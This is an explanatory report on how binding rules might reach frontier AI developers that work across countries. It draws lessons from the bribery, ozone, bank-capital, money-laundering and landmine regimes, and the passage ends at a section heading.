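# Binding rules for frontier AI developers across countries: the coalitions and routes tried so far

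## What makes a rule binding on a company that works in many countries

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. A handful of firms and labs build the most powerful systems, according to *Leading AI companies*, a set of databases kept by the research group Epoch AI. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI in the United States, and DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai in China.

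Epoch AI also publishes an index that combines many tests of a model into one score. From 2023 to the end of 2025, every model at the top of that index came from the United States, and Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months (ranging from four to fourteen). Google DeepMind comes closest to an exception, because Epoch lists it under both the United States and the United Kingdom. Medium 3, from the French company Mistral, scored about 135 in May 2025, while OpenAI's o3, released three weeks earlier, scored about 147.

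Looser measures show a similar distribution across countries. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026) counts 59 "notable" models from the United States in 2025 and 35 from China, and South Korea's science ministry, cited in Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), counts eight from South Korea. Computing power is even more concentrated. Poleg, in *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, calculates from Epoch's data that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated computation used to train frontier models.

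Two host states matter, the United States and China. A host state is a country where a developer has its headquarters or main operations. Nearly every other country is a market state, where developers sell their products but are not based. Some market states, such as Japan and Germany, are middle powers with diplomatic and economic weight. Even they cannot send an inspector to a laboratory in San Francisco or Hangzhou without permission, so any power they have over a developer must come from something other than its location.

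### Norms, pledges and binding rules

A norm is a shared expectation about conduct. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) gives the usual definition, "a standard of appropriate behavior for actors with a given identity", and distinguishes whether a norm exists from whether actors obey it. In its example, the United States kept using landmines in South Korea but also kept explaining why it had to, which it would have had no reason to do without a norm against them.

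A pledge is more definite. It is a public commitment by a company or government that no one can enforce in law. One example is the accord on audits and internal controls that six US companies signed at the White House in September 2026, which Duball classes as self-regulation in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Companies still often keep to voluntary codes because customers, campaigners or their own industry association leave them little choice, as Abbott and Snidal (2010) point out in *Strengthening International Regulation Through Transnational New Governance*.

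A binding rule is a duty that some authority, court or arbitrator can enforce against the company that breaks it. This is narrower than the definition many scholars of world politics use. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) grades an arrangement on three scales: obligation (whether anyone owes a legal duty), precision (whether the text defines the required conduct unambiguously) and delegation (whether third parties have authority to interpret the rule, apply it and settle disputes). A US statute that caps emissions of a pollutant scores high on all three. Other arrangements score higher on some scales than on others. The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere is legally binding and quite precise, but gives third parties almost no authority. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, on security in Europe, was moderately precise and explicitly not binding.

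Abbott and colleagues deliberately do not require enforcement by a coercive sovereign, because virtually no international institution would pass that test. This is reasonable for states, but a company has offices, bank accounts and staff inside some state's jurisdiction, so it makes sense to ask whether anyone can penalize it.

A document's wording does not settle whether it is binding. A declaration that binds nobody could have exactly the same content as a treaty or a statute, as Abbott and colleagues note. In *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, Abbott and Snidal (2000) stress that states, firms and activists often prefer softer forms, such as declarations. These are common where governments still dispute the norm and guard their autonomy, as they plainly do with AI.

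### Five ways a rule reaches a company

A treaty binds the states that join it, but it does not by itself let anyone fine a company. A rule that governments agree on, or that a company announces in a press release, needs a further step before it binds the company. Five such steps are common.

1. A treaty carried out through national law. Each state ratifies the treaty (the formal act by which a signatory accepts its duties) and then passes a statute that applies to firms. Example: the Montreal Protocol of 1987 set limits on ozone-depleting chemicals, and national laws imposed them on manufacturers.
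2. A market-access rule, which makes compliance a condition of selling in a territory, wherever the seller has its home. Example: the European Union's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models, and the European Commission has had the power to fine them since August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).
3. A contract, in which a buyer or some other partner makes the duty a term of the deal. Example: in 2008 Wal-Mart announced new social and environmental requirements for its foreign suppliers, the kind of demand that a buyer can write into a purchase agreement.
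4. A technical standard that a law refers to. The statute states the aim, specialists write the detail, and a company that meets the standard has a ready way to show that it obeys the law. Example: the "harmonised standards" that go with the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems.
5. A pledge later written into law. Example: several developers published safety frameworks of their own accord before California's SB 53 made such frameworks compulsory for frontier labs in January 2026, a duty that The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* sets beside similar laws in New York and Illinois.

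Each of these tends to fail in its own way. Treaties stall at ratification. The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, had adopted 188 conventions by June 2007, and Abbott and Snidal describe states' record of ratifying them as highly uneven. Some treaties add a minimum participation clause, which delays entry into force until enough states, or states with enough of the market, have joined. This protects early joiners from carrying the burden alone, but it also lets hesitant states delay the treaty for everyone.

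The threat of losing access to a market works only on a company that needs that market. This may be a serious limit with Chinese developers. Several of them release open weights, meaning that anyone can download the model and run it, and Epoch AI finds that China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI. A regulator has less leverage over a company that earns little in its market and whose model people there have already downloaded.

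Contracts bind only the parties. A supplier that dislikes Wal-Mart's terms can sell to someone else, and a third party harmed by the supplier usually can't enforce the contract. But contracts can extend a law's requirements to companies the law doesn't cover. *United States*, Tam's legal guide to the new American requirements, advises businesses to review their contracts with AI developers for safety and reporting obligations.

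Standards can arrive late. The EU postponed its duties for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts. The amending law lists the late standards among its reasons. Turning pledges into statutes is attractive because companies have already shown they can meet them. The weakness is that copying what leading firms already do makes the duty enforceable but no more demanding, so the change mostly affects laggards and firms tempted to backslide.

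### Who wants what

Host states and market states want different things from the same company. Abbott and Snidal explain that governments rarely regulate the harm their own firms do abroad because foreigners do not vote, the public at home pays little attention to distant problems, and a costly rule might damage growth. Such regulation also raises concerns about legitimacy. In 2001 an Australian parliamentary committee advised against a bill on the overseas conduct of Australian companies, partly because others might see it as "arrogant, patronizing, paternalistic and racist".

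But their cases were factories and supply chains, which are imperfect parallels for AI. A clothing brand's worst working conditions are usually on another continent, whereas an AI developer trains its models at home, where an accident could hurt people as easily as it could abroad. So a host state has a better reason to regulate AI developers than it had to regulate sweatshops, though it may still refuse to let anyone else write the rules. In October 2026 the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, promised to keep seeking an international agreement on AI security despite American opposition, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

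The host country also has stronger legal power over a developer than the countries where it only sells. In June 2026 a US export-control directive required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not verify nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for every user until the controls were lifted. A market state cannot act so abruptly against a foreign developer's whole business, and its leverage comes from its customers. Brookings concedes that access to the European market has changed how large US technology companies behave, but warns that regulation without home-grown capability only manages dependence.

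Some rules, such as a standard plug shape, become more useful to each company as others adopt them. Rules against harm to outsiders mostly lack this property. If every competitor pays for months of safety testing, the developer that skips it gets to market first. Abbott and Snidal distinguish coordination problems, like the first case, from prisoner's dilemmas, in which each party does better by defecting although all would do better if nobody did. They class the regulation of business conduct as a prisoner's dilemma. This explains why a developer might sincerely favour a rule for everyone and still refuse to go first. It also gives reason to be suspicious when a market leader asks for regulation, since a firm that already employs a large safety team loses little from a law that requires one, while a smaller rival could lose a good deal. And with Chinese models some months behind, an American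 developer can always argue that a rule binding only Americans would give the lead to someone else.

A public body inspecting a developer would need to know how it trained a model, on what data and at what scale. Stanford HAI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose training code, parameter counts, dataset sizes or training duration for several of their most resource-intensive systems. The companies have ordinary commercial reasons to withhold these details, which would help competitors, but this leaves the regulator dependent on the companies it regulates. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) records that in November 2026 the Commission put questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. The companies themselves held the logs of their systems.

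### What each partner brings to a coalition

Only states can supply legal power. Private groups can write, promote and monitor a code, and even rule on who has complied with it, but they cannot impose a fine or close a border. They rely on economic and social pressure and on the implicit threat that a state will step in.

Campaigners use publicity to put pressure on companies. They have often had the best results when they targeted a company with a reputation to protect, such as Nike over labour conditions, or retailers that could impose standards throughout their supply chains. They have also exposed company codes that were shams. An AI developer that sells mainly to other businesses may be a harder target than a shoe brand, though its business customers also have reputations to protect.

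Trade unions can inspect a company from inside, because their members are there all year and know about problems that an official on a scheduled visit could miss. The ILO gives workers a formal role in its structure: their delegates hold a quarter of the votes in its governing organs, the same share as employers, and states hold the other half. In AI laboratories the insiders are engineers and researchers, and the whistleblower protections in SB 53 serve a similar purpose by making it safer for them to speak.

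Trade bodies, the associations that represent an industry's companies, bring both technical detail and lobbying. The two are difficult to separate because the people who know what a test can measure often work for the company that would have to pass it. Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2026) reports that industry supplied 13% of the witnesses at AI hearings in the US Congress in 2017 and 37% in 2025, while the academic share fell to 15%. SiliconANGLE (2026) took the trend as a sign that AI companies were starting to use their political influence. The EU tries, at least on paper, to balance interests by giving the AI Act's advisory forum one co-chair for commercial views and one for all others.

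### Four tests

A reader can tell fairly quickly whether a document binds a frontier developer by asking who is obliged, who can check compliance, what follows a breach, and whether the rule reaches the firms that matter.

The first three draw on the scales of Abbott and colleagues: the first on obligation, and the second and third on delegation. Their remaining scale, precision, matters to all three, since nobody can check whether a company has met a duty to "act responsibly". The fourth has no counterpart in their scheme, which leaves out a rule's effects so that they can be studied separately. A rule can meet all four and still be a bad one, such as a law that requires every developer to file a meaningless form or face ruinous penalties.

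Suppose ten developers sign an invented pledge, the Harbour Statement. They promise to test each new model before release for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and to publish the results. Suppose also that Norland, an invented country of four million people, passes a Model Testing Act requiring the same tests.

| Test | Harbour Statement | Norland's Model Testing Act |
|---|---|---|
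| Who is obliged? | No one in law; ten companies have given their word | Every company that sells a large model in Norland |
| Who can check? | Anyone, but only from what the companies publish | An inspectorate that can demand the files and rerun the tests |
| What follows a breach? | Bad press, perhaps a lost customer | A fine of up to 3% of worldwide revenue, then a ban on sales |
| Does it reach the firms that matter? | Yes, if the ten include all the leaders, and for as long as they stay | Only the firms that want Norland's customers |

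The testing duty is worded identically in the first three rows, but its enforcement differs greatly. If a signatory of the Harbour Statement skips the tests to release a month before a rival, the other nine signatories can do little more than complain, whereas in Norland the inspectorate opens a case.

The size of the penalty also matters. New York's RAISE Act, a real law that takes effect in January 2027, covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and sets a maximum penalty of $1 million for a first violation, as The Paypers reports. That is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company just over the threshold and far less for the largest developers, whereas Norland's 3% would be a serious expense.

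But the last row favours the pledge. A developer that finds the Norland tests too slow can stop selling there, and four million customers may not be worth the trouble. If twenty of Norland's neighbours pass the same act, withdrawing costs the developer far more, which is the usual reason market states form a coalition.

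## From 1977: rules agreed first among the countries where the firms were based

Several of the rules that multinational firms obey today began in countries where the firms were based, unlike Norland, which had only customers. A government tightened the law on its own firms, then needed other home countries to do the same. Rules on bribery, ozone-depleting chemicals, bank capital and money laundering all took roughly this path, although governments agreed the rules on bank capital and money laundering without a treaty.

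### Bribery

In the mid-1970s, after inquiries by the Securities and Exchange Commission, more than 400 US companies admitted to questionable payments, many of them to foreign officials. Congress responded in 1977 with the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, the first law in any country to make it a crime for its own companies and citizens to bribe foreign officials. The act relied on extraterritoriality, the principle that a state can apply its laws to its companies' conduct abroad.

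Other rich countries punished people who bribed officials at home but did nothing about bribes paid abroad. In several, companies could even deduct foreign bribes from their taxable income. US firms complained that they were losing contracts to rivals that were free to bribe foreign officials, and their reasoning was sound. A firm that pays a bribe can win a contract, a licence or a land deal, even though corruption raises costs for investors in general (Jensen and Malesky 2017, *Nonstate Actors and Compliance with International Agreements*).

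In 1988 Congress softened parts of the act rather than repealing it, and required the president to open talks with the other members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies. A working group began in 1989, governments concluded the Anti-Bribery Convention in 1997, and it came into force in February 1999. American exporters had good reason to dislike the 1977 law, but once it bound them they had reason to want other countries to adopt similar rules, and a vague text would not have helped them. Jensen and Malesky credit US pressure with making the convention more demanding than shallow agreements, which states can comply with without changing anything.

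The entry-into-force clause addressed the fear of going first. The convention would take effect once five of the ten largest exporters, together accounting for at least 60% of the ten countries' combined exports, had ratified it. If that had not happened by the end of 1998, any two willing ratifiers could have brought it into force between themselves. Exports were a sensible measure because the complaint had been about lost exports. The original signatories accounted for 63.9% of world exports and 85.1% of overseas direct investment, so most of the firms that mattered at the time were based in a signatory country.

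Each state then had to pass its own criminal statute. The aim, according to the official commentary reproduced in Pieth (2014), was "functional equivalence" among national measures, and uniform laws were not required. This made joining easier, but it left prosecution entirely to the home state, and it was hard to detect a government that passed a good statute and never enforced it.

The convention relies on peer review. Officials from other member states review each country and publish a report that the country cannot block. In the early rounds, reviewers checked the wording of laws and then whether governments were applying them properly. In the third round, which the working group began in December 2009, they used site visits and detailed accounts of particular cases to examine whether states were punishing their own firms. Reviewers criticized Australia because 28 referrals to its federal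 police had led to only one case with prosecutions. But the group's only power is to embarrass countries, and its chair, Drago Kos, conceded that a country that cares little about its image might not do much.

Enforcement increased after the third round. Jensen and Malesky count about 80 new investigations across the member states in the four years before it and 150 in the four years after, while fines more than doubled to a total of $3.5 billion. A handful of countries did most of the enforcement, and the OECD's secretary-general said in 2013 that over half of the parties had little or none.

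#### Did firms bribe less?

A company that fears prosecution will lie about bribery or skip the question, so an ordinary survey could show a fall in bribery when firms had only become less honest in their answers. In a large annual survey that covers foreign firms in Vietnam, the share of firms from member states that refused to answer a direct question on bribes did rise after the third round began, from about 26% to 33%.

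Jensen and Malesky got around this with a list experiment. They gave a randomly chosen half of the firms a list of three harmless ways to speed up a business registration, such as hiring a local law firm, and asked only how many the firm had used. The other half got the same list plus a fourth item, an "informal charge". The first group averaged 1.629 activities and the second 1.882. Since the groups were otherwise alike, the difference of 0.253 means that about 25% of firms had paid a bribe, though nobody can tell which ones.

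They then compared firms that entered Vietnam before 2010 with later entrants. Among the earlier entrants, 30% of firms from member states had bribed, against 21% of firms from non-members, mainly Taiwanese and Singaporean. Among the later entrants, the share was eight percentage points lower for firms from member states but higher, at nearly 27%, for firms from non-members.

The article's main estimate, adjusted for industry and firm characteristics, is that the convention reduced the growth of bribery by 19.3 points. In the same model, bribery by non-members' firms rose by 14.4 points, so bribery by members' firms fell by about five points. Roughly three quarters of the effect is bribes that members' firms would have started paying if they had followed the same trend as non-members' firms.

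Enforcement by home governments made a large difference. Firms from member states that investigated and punished nobody bribed about as often as before. Where the home government had taken at least some enforcement action, bribery fell by 22.5 points relative to the non-members' trend, or about eight points in absolute terms. Jensen and Malesky conclude that reputation alone can hold firms' bribery steady in a country where bribery is rising, but that reducing it takes investigations and sanctions. The evidence for reputation's effect is less consistent than the evidence for enforcement. In the model with firm controls, the estimate for states without enforcement is not statistically significant at the usual thresholds, although a separate comparison of Japanese and South Korean firms with Taiwanese and Singaporean ones finds a significant gap of 21 points.

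This result covers only one host country and only bribes paid at registration. The data on kickbacks for government contracts do not allow a before-and-after comparison. Because both lists included hiring a law firm as a harmless item, the experiment would not detect a company that stopped paying officials itself and let its lawyers pay them instead.

The rise in bribery among non-members' firms is more troubling. Chapman, Jensen and colleagues (2021) use the term "regulatory leakage" for cases in which a regime reduces a behaviour among the actors it covers but encourages it among others. According to the Duke Center for International Development's *Did OECD Anti-Bribery Convention Increase Bribery*, the increase was large enough to cancel out the fall among members' firms. In their own shorter summary, Jensen and Malesky list other possible causes, such as a general increase in bribery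 in Vietnam or officials demanding more bribes from non-members' firms to make up for lost income, and leave open the effect on global bribery.

This also affects the 19.3-point estimate, which uses non-members' firms to represent what would have happened without the convention. If the convention itself increased bribery by those firms, the estimate overstates its effect on members' firms.

### Ozone

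Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, stable chemicals used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which screens out ultraviolet light. The United States banned most aerosol uses in 1978. In 1980 DuPont, the largest manufacturer, and other producers and users formed the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy to resist further restrictions.

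In September 1986 the Alliance and DuPont both changed position and accepted an international limit. By then campaigners had taken the US environmental regulator to court, and a second round of American-only rules had become a real prospect. The companies now faced a choice between domestic and worldwide regulation, and a worldwide limit would at least apply to European and Japanese producers too. DuPont had also researched substitutes, which cost more than CFCs and would sell only if governments restricted the cheaper product. Historians disagree about how much weight to give this commercial motive, but DuPont still cared about profit when it accepted the limit.

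Twenty-four countries negotiated the Montreal Protocol in 1987. It was to take effect on 1 January 1989 if at least eleven parties had ratified it and together accounted for two-thirds of the world's CFC consumption in 1986. Eleven small countries therefore could not have brought it into force on their own, and a large producing country could ratify knowing that most of its competitors' customers would also be in countries bound by the treaty.

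The parties also agreed to ban trade in the controlled chemicals with countries that did not join the treaty. Without the ban, a manufacturer could have moved its plant to a country outside the treaty and kept selling to those inside it. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* lists the prevention of such moves among the reasons the treaty worked.

Poorer countries objected, fairly, that they had caused little of the damage and were being asked to give up cheap refrigeration. China and India stayed out at first, but joined soon after the parties created a fund in 1990, paid for by rich countries, to cover the extra cost of switching. The economist Scott Barrett argues in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that these payments made the threat of sanctions fair, since it is hard to justify punishing a country for refusing a bargain that would leave it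 worse off. The payments also shifted the enforcement problem to the rich countries, which now had to be made to pay.

The protocol did very well. Every member of the United Nations eventually ratified it. Developed countries phased out CFCs by 1995 and the rest of the world by 2010, according to *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy*. *How to Enforce Climate Agreements with Trade Measures*, a commentary republished by the Institute of Directors, predicts that the ozone layer will return to its pre-1980 level within a few decades. Inside Climate News reports in *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* that people credit the treaty with preventing hundreds of millions of cases of skin cancer, though any such figure depends on a guess about how many CFCs the world would have used without it.

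It is harder to say how much of the success was due to the trade ban. The harm was easy to explain to the public, scientists agreed on its cause, and substitutes existed. For most countries the benefits exceeded the costs, and for some influential ones they justified acting alone. A treaty with weaker clauses might therefore also have done fairly well. But there is some direct evidence that the ban helped. *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) cites work by Wagner showing that, because of the trade restriction, early ratification by some countries caused others to ratify.

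### Barrett's theory of self-enforcing treaties

Barrett's *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* starts from the fact that no one can force a state to join a treaty or to stay in one. A treaty will last only if every member does better by staying than by leaving, given what the others would then do. Barrett calls such a treaty self-enforcing.

In a hypothetical group of ten equal countries, each country that complies with a rule loses 6.5 and gives every country, including itself, a benefit of 1. If all ten comply, each gains 10 and loses 6.5, leaving it 3.5 better off than if none did. But a country that complied alone would lose 6.5 and gain only 1, so it does not comply.

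Suppose seven countries sign a treaty. Each member gets 7 − 6.5 = 0.5. If one leaves, the other six would get 6 − 6.5 = −0.5 each by continuing, so they would stop too, and every country would get 0. A country considering leaving can foresee this, so it stays.

The three outsiders do much better, because each gets 7 without giving anything up. An outsider that joined would become the eighth member and get only 8 − 6.5 = 1.5, so it stays out and the treaty stops at seven members.

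A trade measure changes the sums. Let each outsider lose 0.8 for every country in the treaty, because each member restricts trade with it.

| Countries already in the treaty | Outsider's payoff without trade measures | Outsider's payoff with trade measures | Its payoff if it joins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| 7 | 7 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 8 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| 9 | 9 | 1.8 | 3.5 |

An outsider facing seven members now slightly prefers to join. This eighth member makes joining more attractive to the next country, and soon all ten are in. The tipping point is seven because an outsider facing six members still prefers to stay out.

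The same thing in symbols: let *c* be the cost of complying, *b* the benefit that each complying country gives to everyone, *s* the outsider's loss per member, and *k* the number of members. The outsider gets *kb* − *ks* by staying out and (*k* + 1)*b* − *c* by joining. Joining is better when

*k* > (*c* − *b*) / *s*.

Here the tipping point is 5.5 / 0.8 = 6.875, so seven members are enough. A weaker trade measure raises the number. If outsiders lost only 0.6 per member, the tipping point would be above nine. A lone outsider faces at most nine members, so the measure would never make it join.

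(It is a coincidence of these numbers that the treaty without trade measures also stops at seven. That seven comes from the cost of complying, and the tipping point comes mostly from the size of the trade loss.)

With trade measures there are two stable results, one where every country has joined and one where none has. The ten countries could easily get stuck with no members, because the first country to comply and restrict trade would lose a lot and gain very little. A minimum participation clause set at seven removes that risk. If the seventh country never ratifies, the early ones have no obligations, and if it does, each of them gains at least 0.5.

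Barrett and Dannenberg tested both arrangements in a laboratory. In one version, a single player's vote was enough to link trade to the common good for the whole group. In the other, the link took effect only if enough players voted for it to pass the tipping point. Groups attempted the link more often in the first version, but they succeeded more often and earned more in the second. The difference in earnings was especially large when the gains from trade were small compared with the gains from cooperating on the common good. A laboratory game is very different from a treaty conference, but the result suggests that players will not reliably reach the good outcome just because it exists.

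#### Why big problems are hard

Barrett concludes that cooperation is often hardest to achieve when there is most to gain from it. In the example, if the cost of complying falls from 6.5 to 2.5, full cooperation becomes worth 7.5 to each country, more than twice as much as before. But without trade measures, only three countries will now sign. Each of the three gets 3 − 2.5 = 0.5, while a fourth country would get only 1.5 by joining, compared with the 3 it already gets by staying out. The treaty is now worth keeping with fewer members, so fewer are under any pressure to stay.

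Barrett's *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998) proves, in a model of this type, that only a "small" number of countries can sustain full cooperation. Depending on the problem, the limit can be below three countries or at least 200.

Diplomats often report that states keep their treaty promises. Barrett thinks this is at least partly because states avoid promising much. Negotiators can get every country to sign by asking for little, and free riding then takes the form of a treaty in which every country does too little. He also argues that a threat strong enough to stop states from leaving will stop them from cheating too, since staying in but ignoring all the rules is about as bad as leaving. When Russia threatened not to meet its ozone obligations, the other parties hinted at trade restrictions, and the hint worked.

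#### What the example leaves out

The example assumes that the trade measures hurt only outsiders, but a country that restricts trade also loses some itself. Suppose each member lost 0.2 for every outsider. With seven members and three outsiders, each member would lose 0.6, which is more than the 0.5 that membership was worth. The seven would then do better to drop the measures, and an outsider that can work this out has no reason to fear them. The members might keep the measures if they were confident that the others would join quickly, but that confidence is a weak basis for a treaty.

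In Barrett's view, Montreal's threat to ban trade with non-parties was believable mainly because of trade leakage. If a party cut its own CFC production but kept buying from abroad, the business would move to non-parties. Leakage therefore made it costly for a country to act alone, and it also gave members a selfish reason to carry out the ban.

This condition might partly hold for AI. A state that restrains its own developers could lose customers and engineers to a rival abroad, which is a kind of leakage and a reason to keep the rival's products out. But downloads are harder to stop at a border than shipments of CFCs.

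The example also assumes that outsiders don't retaliate when punished. Barrett and Dannenberg criticize the economist William Nordhaus for assuming this in his proposal for a "climate club" that would put tariffs on non-members. They argue that a promise never to retaliate is not credible, and that once retaliation is possible, the treaty is more likely to be a prisoners' dilemma with no tipping point. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, warns that strong trade restrictions may lack legitimacy as well as credibility.

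The ten countries are also equal, and none of them contains a company. Real countries differ greatly in size, and a large host state that stays out could do more harm to a treaty than several small ones. A government's estimate of what compliance costs also often comes from the firms that would have to comply. When DuPont accepted limits, the cost the US government had to worry about fell, which no formula about outsiders would have predicted.

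### Banks

A bank holds capital, mostly its shareholders' money, to absorb losses before depositors lose money. Capital is expensive, so a bank that holds less can lend more cheaply. After the Latin American debt crisis of 1982, Congress told US regulators to set firmer minimums and to press other countries to do the same. Like American exporters, American banks had complained of losing business to foreign rivals, in their case Japanese banks that held less capital.

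In January 1987 the US regulators and the Bank of England announced a joint standard. The coalition had only two members, but they hosted the world's two most important financial centres, New York and London, and any bank with international ambitions had to be in both. This clearly implied that foreign banks there might have to meet the standard too. Japan, which had the most to lose from a rule written without it, reached an agreement with them within the year. The European Union's AI Act uses access to its market in much the same way.

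The Basel Committee, a group of central bankers and supervisors from the leading economies, adopted the capital accord in July 1988. By the end of 1992, banks had to hold capital worth 8% of their assets, weighted by risk. A $100 loan to a company counted in full and needed $8 of capital, a $100 mortgage counted for half and needed $4, and a $100 loan to a rich country's government needed none.

In return for Japan's agreement, the accord let Japanese banks count 45% of the unrealized gains on their large shareholdings as capital. This helped the banks until Japanese share prices collapsed in the 1990s, which wiped out much of that capital.

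The accord became binding when national supervisors wrote it into the rules that a bank must follow to keep its licence, which they can enforce by closing the bank. It was not a treaty, so no state ratified it. More than a hundred countries eventually adopted it, most of which had no part in writing it.

A working party of the Basel Committee reported in 1999 that average capital at major banks in the leading economies had risen from 9.3% of risk-weighted assets in 1988 to 11.2% in 1996. It could not say with confidence how much of the rise came from the accord and how much from investors who wanted safer banks anyway. The ratio also made some banks look safer than they were, because a mediocre corporate loan and an excellent one required the same $8 of capital per $100 lent. A bank could sell the excellent loan, keep the mediocre one and report the same ratio despite holding riskier loans.

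### Money laundering

The leading industrial countries set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989. Lawfare describes it as a 65-person body in Paris that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing and reviews how countries apply them. Its non-binding recommendations call on governments to make banks identify their customers, keep records and report suspicious transactions. Banks have these duties only once their own country has passed a law imposing them.

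The FATF's best-known tool is its set of public lists of countries that fall short of its standards, including a "blacklist" for the worst. Being listed carries no fine. The usual explanation for the lists' influence is what the political scientist Julia Morse calls market enforcement, in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019). Banks and investors read a listing as news about risk and may pull back from the country. Its government then changes the law to bring the money back. This works only if markets trust the FATF's judgement and the listed country is competing for capital. Morse reports that her analysis of the FATF supports this explanation.

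If she is right, private banks enforce the rules even though they are themselves among the targets. They punish a risky country by avoiding it, and they do so for ordinary commercial reasons rather than as a sacrifice for the common good, so the credibility problem in Barrett's model hardly arises.

But the statistics are disputed. *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do* (Case-Ruchala and Nance, 2021) reports results that, like some earlier findings, call the market mechanism into question. The paper was a conference draft labelled as work in progress, so it does not settle the matter. Even if the market mechanism is weak, the lists could still work, because governments may respond to a listing out of embarrassment or because they expect pressure from the powerful states behind the FATF. The difference matters to anyone who wants to copy the approach. A credible list might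 be enough if markets enforce it, but if enforcement depends on powerful states, an equally good list published by a group of middle powers could have very little effect.

### How treaties have done on average

Four well-known cases are a biased sample, because people tend to write about the agreements that worked. Hoffman and colleagues (2022) reviewed the wider record in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). They collected 224 studies of the effects of treaties and combined the results of the 82 stronger ones.

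Most treaties had failed to produce their intended effects, except those on trade and finance. *Ethical and Practical Considerations for an Agreement to Ensure Equitable Vaccine Access*, a commentary that draws on the review, reports that the treaties that did work seemed to do so more through socialization and changing norms than through long-term legal processes. It also reports that enforcement mechanisms were the only feature negotiators could choose that might make treaties in other fields more effective.

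The finding on enforcement fits the Vietnamese survey and Barrett's model fairly well, but it is weaker than it sounds. States choose which treaties to join and which clauses to accept, and they probably accept enforcement most readily where they already expect to comply. A comparison of treaties with and without enforcement would then attribute to the clause compliance that would have happened anyway. The same problem may affect the results for trade and finance, where a government that breaks the rules can soon lose something it wants, such as a foreign market or a lender. That risk may explain the results better than anything in the treaties' texts.

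"Enforcement" can also cover very different measures, and the protocol for a related review, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, grouped legal penalties and fines with naming and shaming. By that definition, the OECD's peer reviews count as enforcement even for a member state that has never prosecuted anyone. Firms from those states were the ones whose bribery in Vietnam did not fall.

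An average over hundreds of studies is also a poor guide to any single treaty. The review combined agreements on human rights, security, the environment and other subjects, whose outcomes have little in common. It shows that an AI treaty without enforcement is unlikely to work, but it is less useful for judging a treaty that the largest host states want and their companies have decided they can accept. The bribery convention, the ozone protocol and the capital accord all began that way.

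## From 1997: rules won by smaller states, campaigners and trade unions

Canada and a group of smaller states completed the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines in 1997 without the United States, China or Russia, none of which has ever joined. Since then, seafarers' unions, garment workers' unions and health officials have also placed duties on companies through treaties and contracts that no large state could block alone.

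### Landmines and cluster munitions

An anti-personnel mine explodes when someone steps on or touches it, sometimes decades after the war has ended. In the mid-1990s, governments discussed limits on mines under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Decisions required consensus, and the heaviest users of mines refused to accept a ban.

In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, hosted a conference in Ottawa with 50 states and 24 observers. At its end he invited governments to return in fourteen months to sign a finished treaty banning landmines. According to the Canadian Library of Parliament, cited in Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), governments worked closely with campaign groups, like-minded smaller countries and middle powers formed a bloc, and together they chose to bypass the UN's consensus procedure. The campaigners had organized as the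 International Campaign to Ban Landmines, which won the Nobel Peace Prize two months before the signing.

Under consensus every state has a veto. In Ottawa an unwilling state could only stay away, so it couldn't weaken the text but wasn't bound by it either. The Mine Ban Treaty would take effect once any 40 countries had ratified it, whereas the ozone and bribery agreements couldn't take effect until the countries with most of the consumption or exports had joined. The mine treaty could therefore start without a single major producer of mines, and it did so in March 1999, faster than any earlier multilateral arms treaty.

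The treaty forbids its members to make, keep, trade or use anti-personnel mines "under any circumstances". They have four years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear minefields. They must also impose criminal penalties on people who break the ban, and this is how the ban applies to arms companies in member states. The treaty has no inspectorate, so members report on themselves. The campaigners also publish an annual survey, *Landmine Monitor*, that names countries they believe have broken the rules.

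Norway used the same approach a decade later for cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. Many of these bombs fail to explode on landing and can explode later, as mines do. The Convention on Cluster Munitions dates from 2008. By September 2026 it had 112 full members, and another 12 countries had signed but not ratified it, according to Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions* (2026).

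Members have mostly kept their promises. Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025) reports that 94 states have finished destroying their stocks, more than 55 million mines in all. Greece and Ukraine missed their deadlines by well over a decade. For cluster munitions, Human Rights Watch knows of no confirmed use by any member since 2008. But these figures have the same weakness as other treaty statistics, because a country that expects to need a weapon is less likely to join a treaty banning it.

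The ban may also have changed behaviour in countries that never joined. Global Rift says that for years even the major holdouts largely avoided using anti-personnel mines. The Monitor's 2025 list of producers includes 12 non-members, but only four (India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea) appeared to be actively producing or developing mines. The United States had stopped exporting mines in 1992, five years before the treaty, so at least some of this restraint came from the campaign and domestic politics rather than the treaty.

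#### Why Textron stopped

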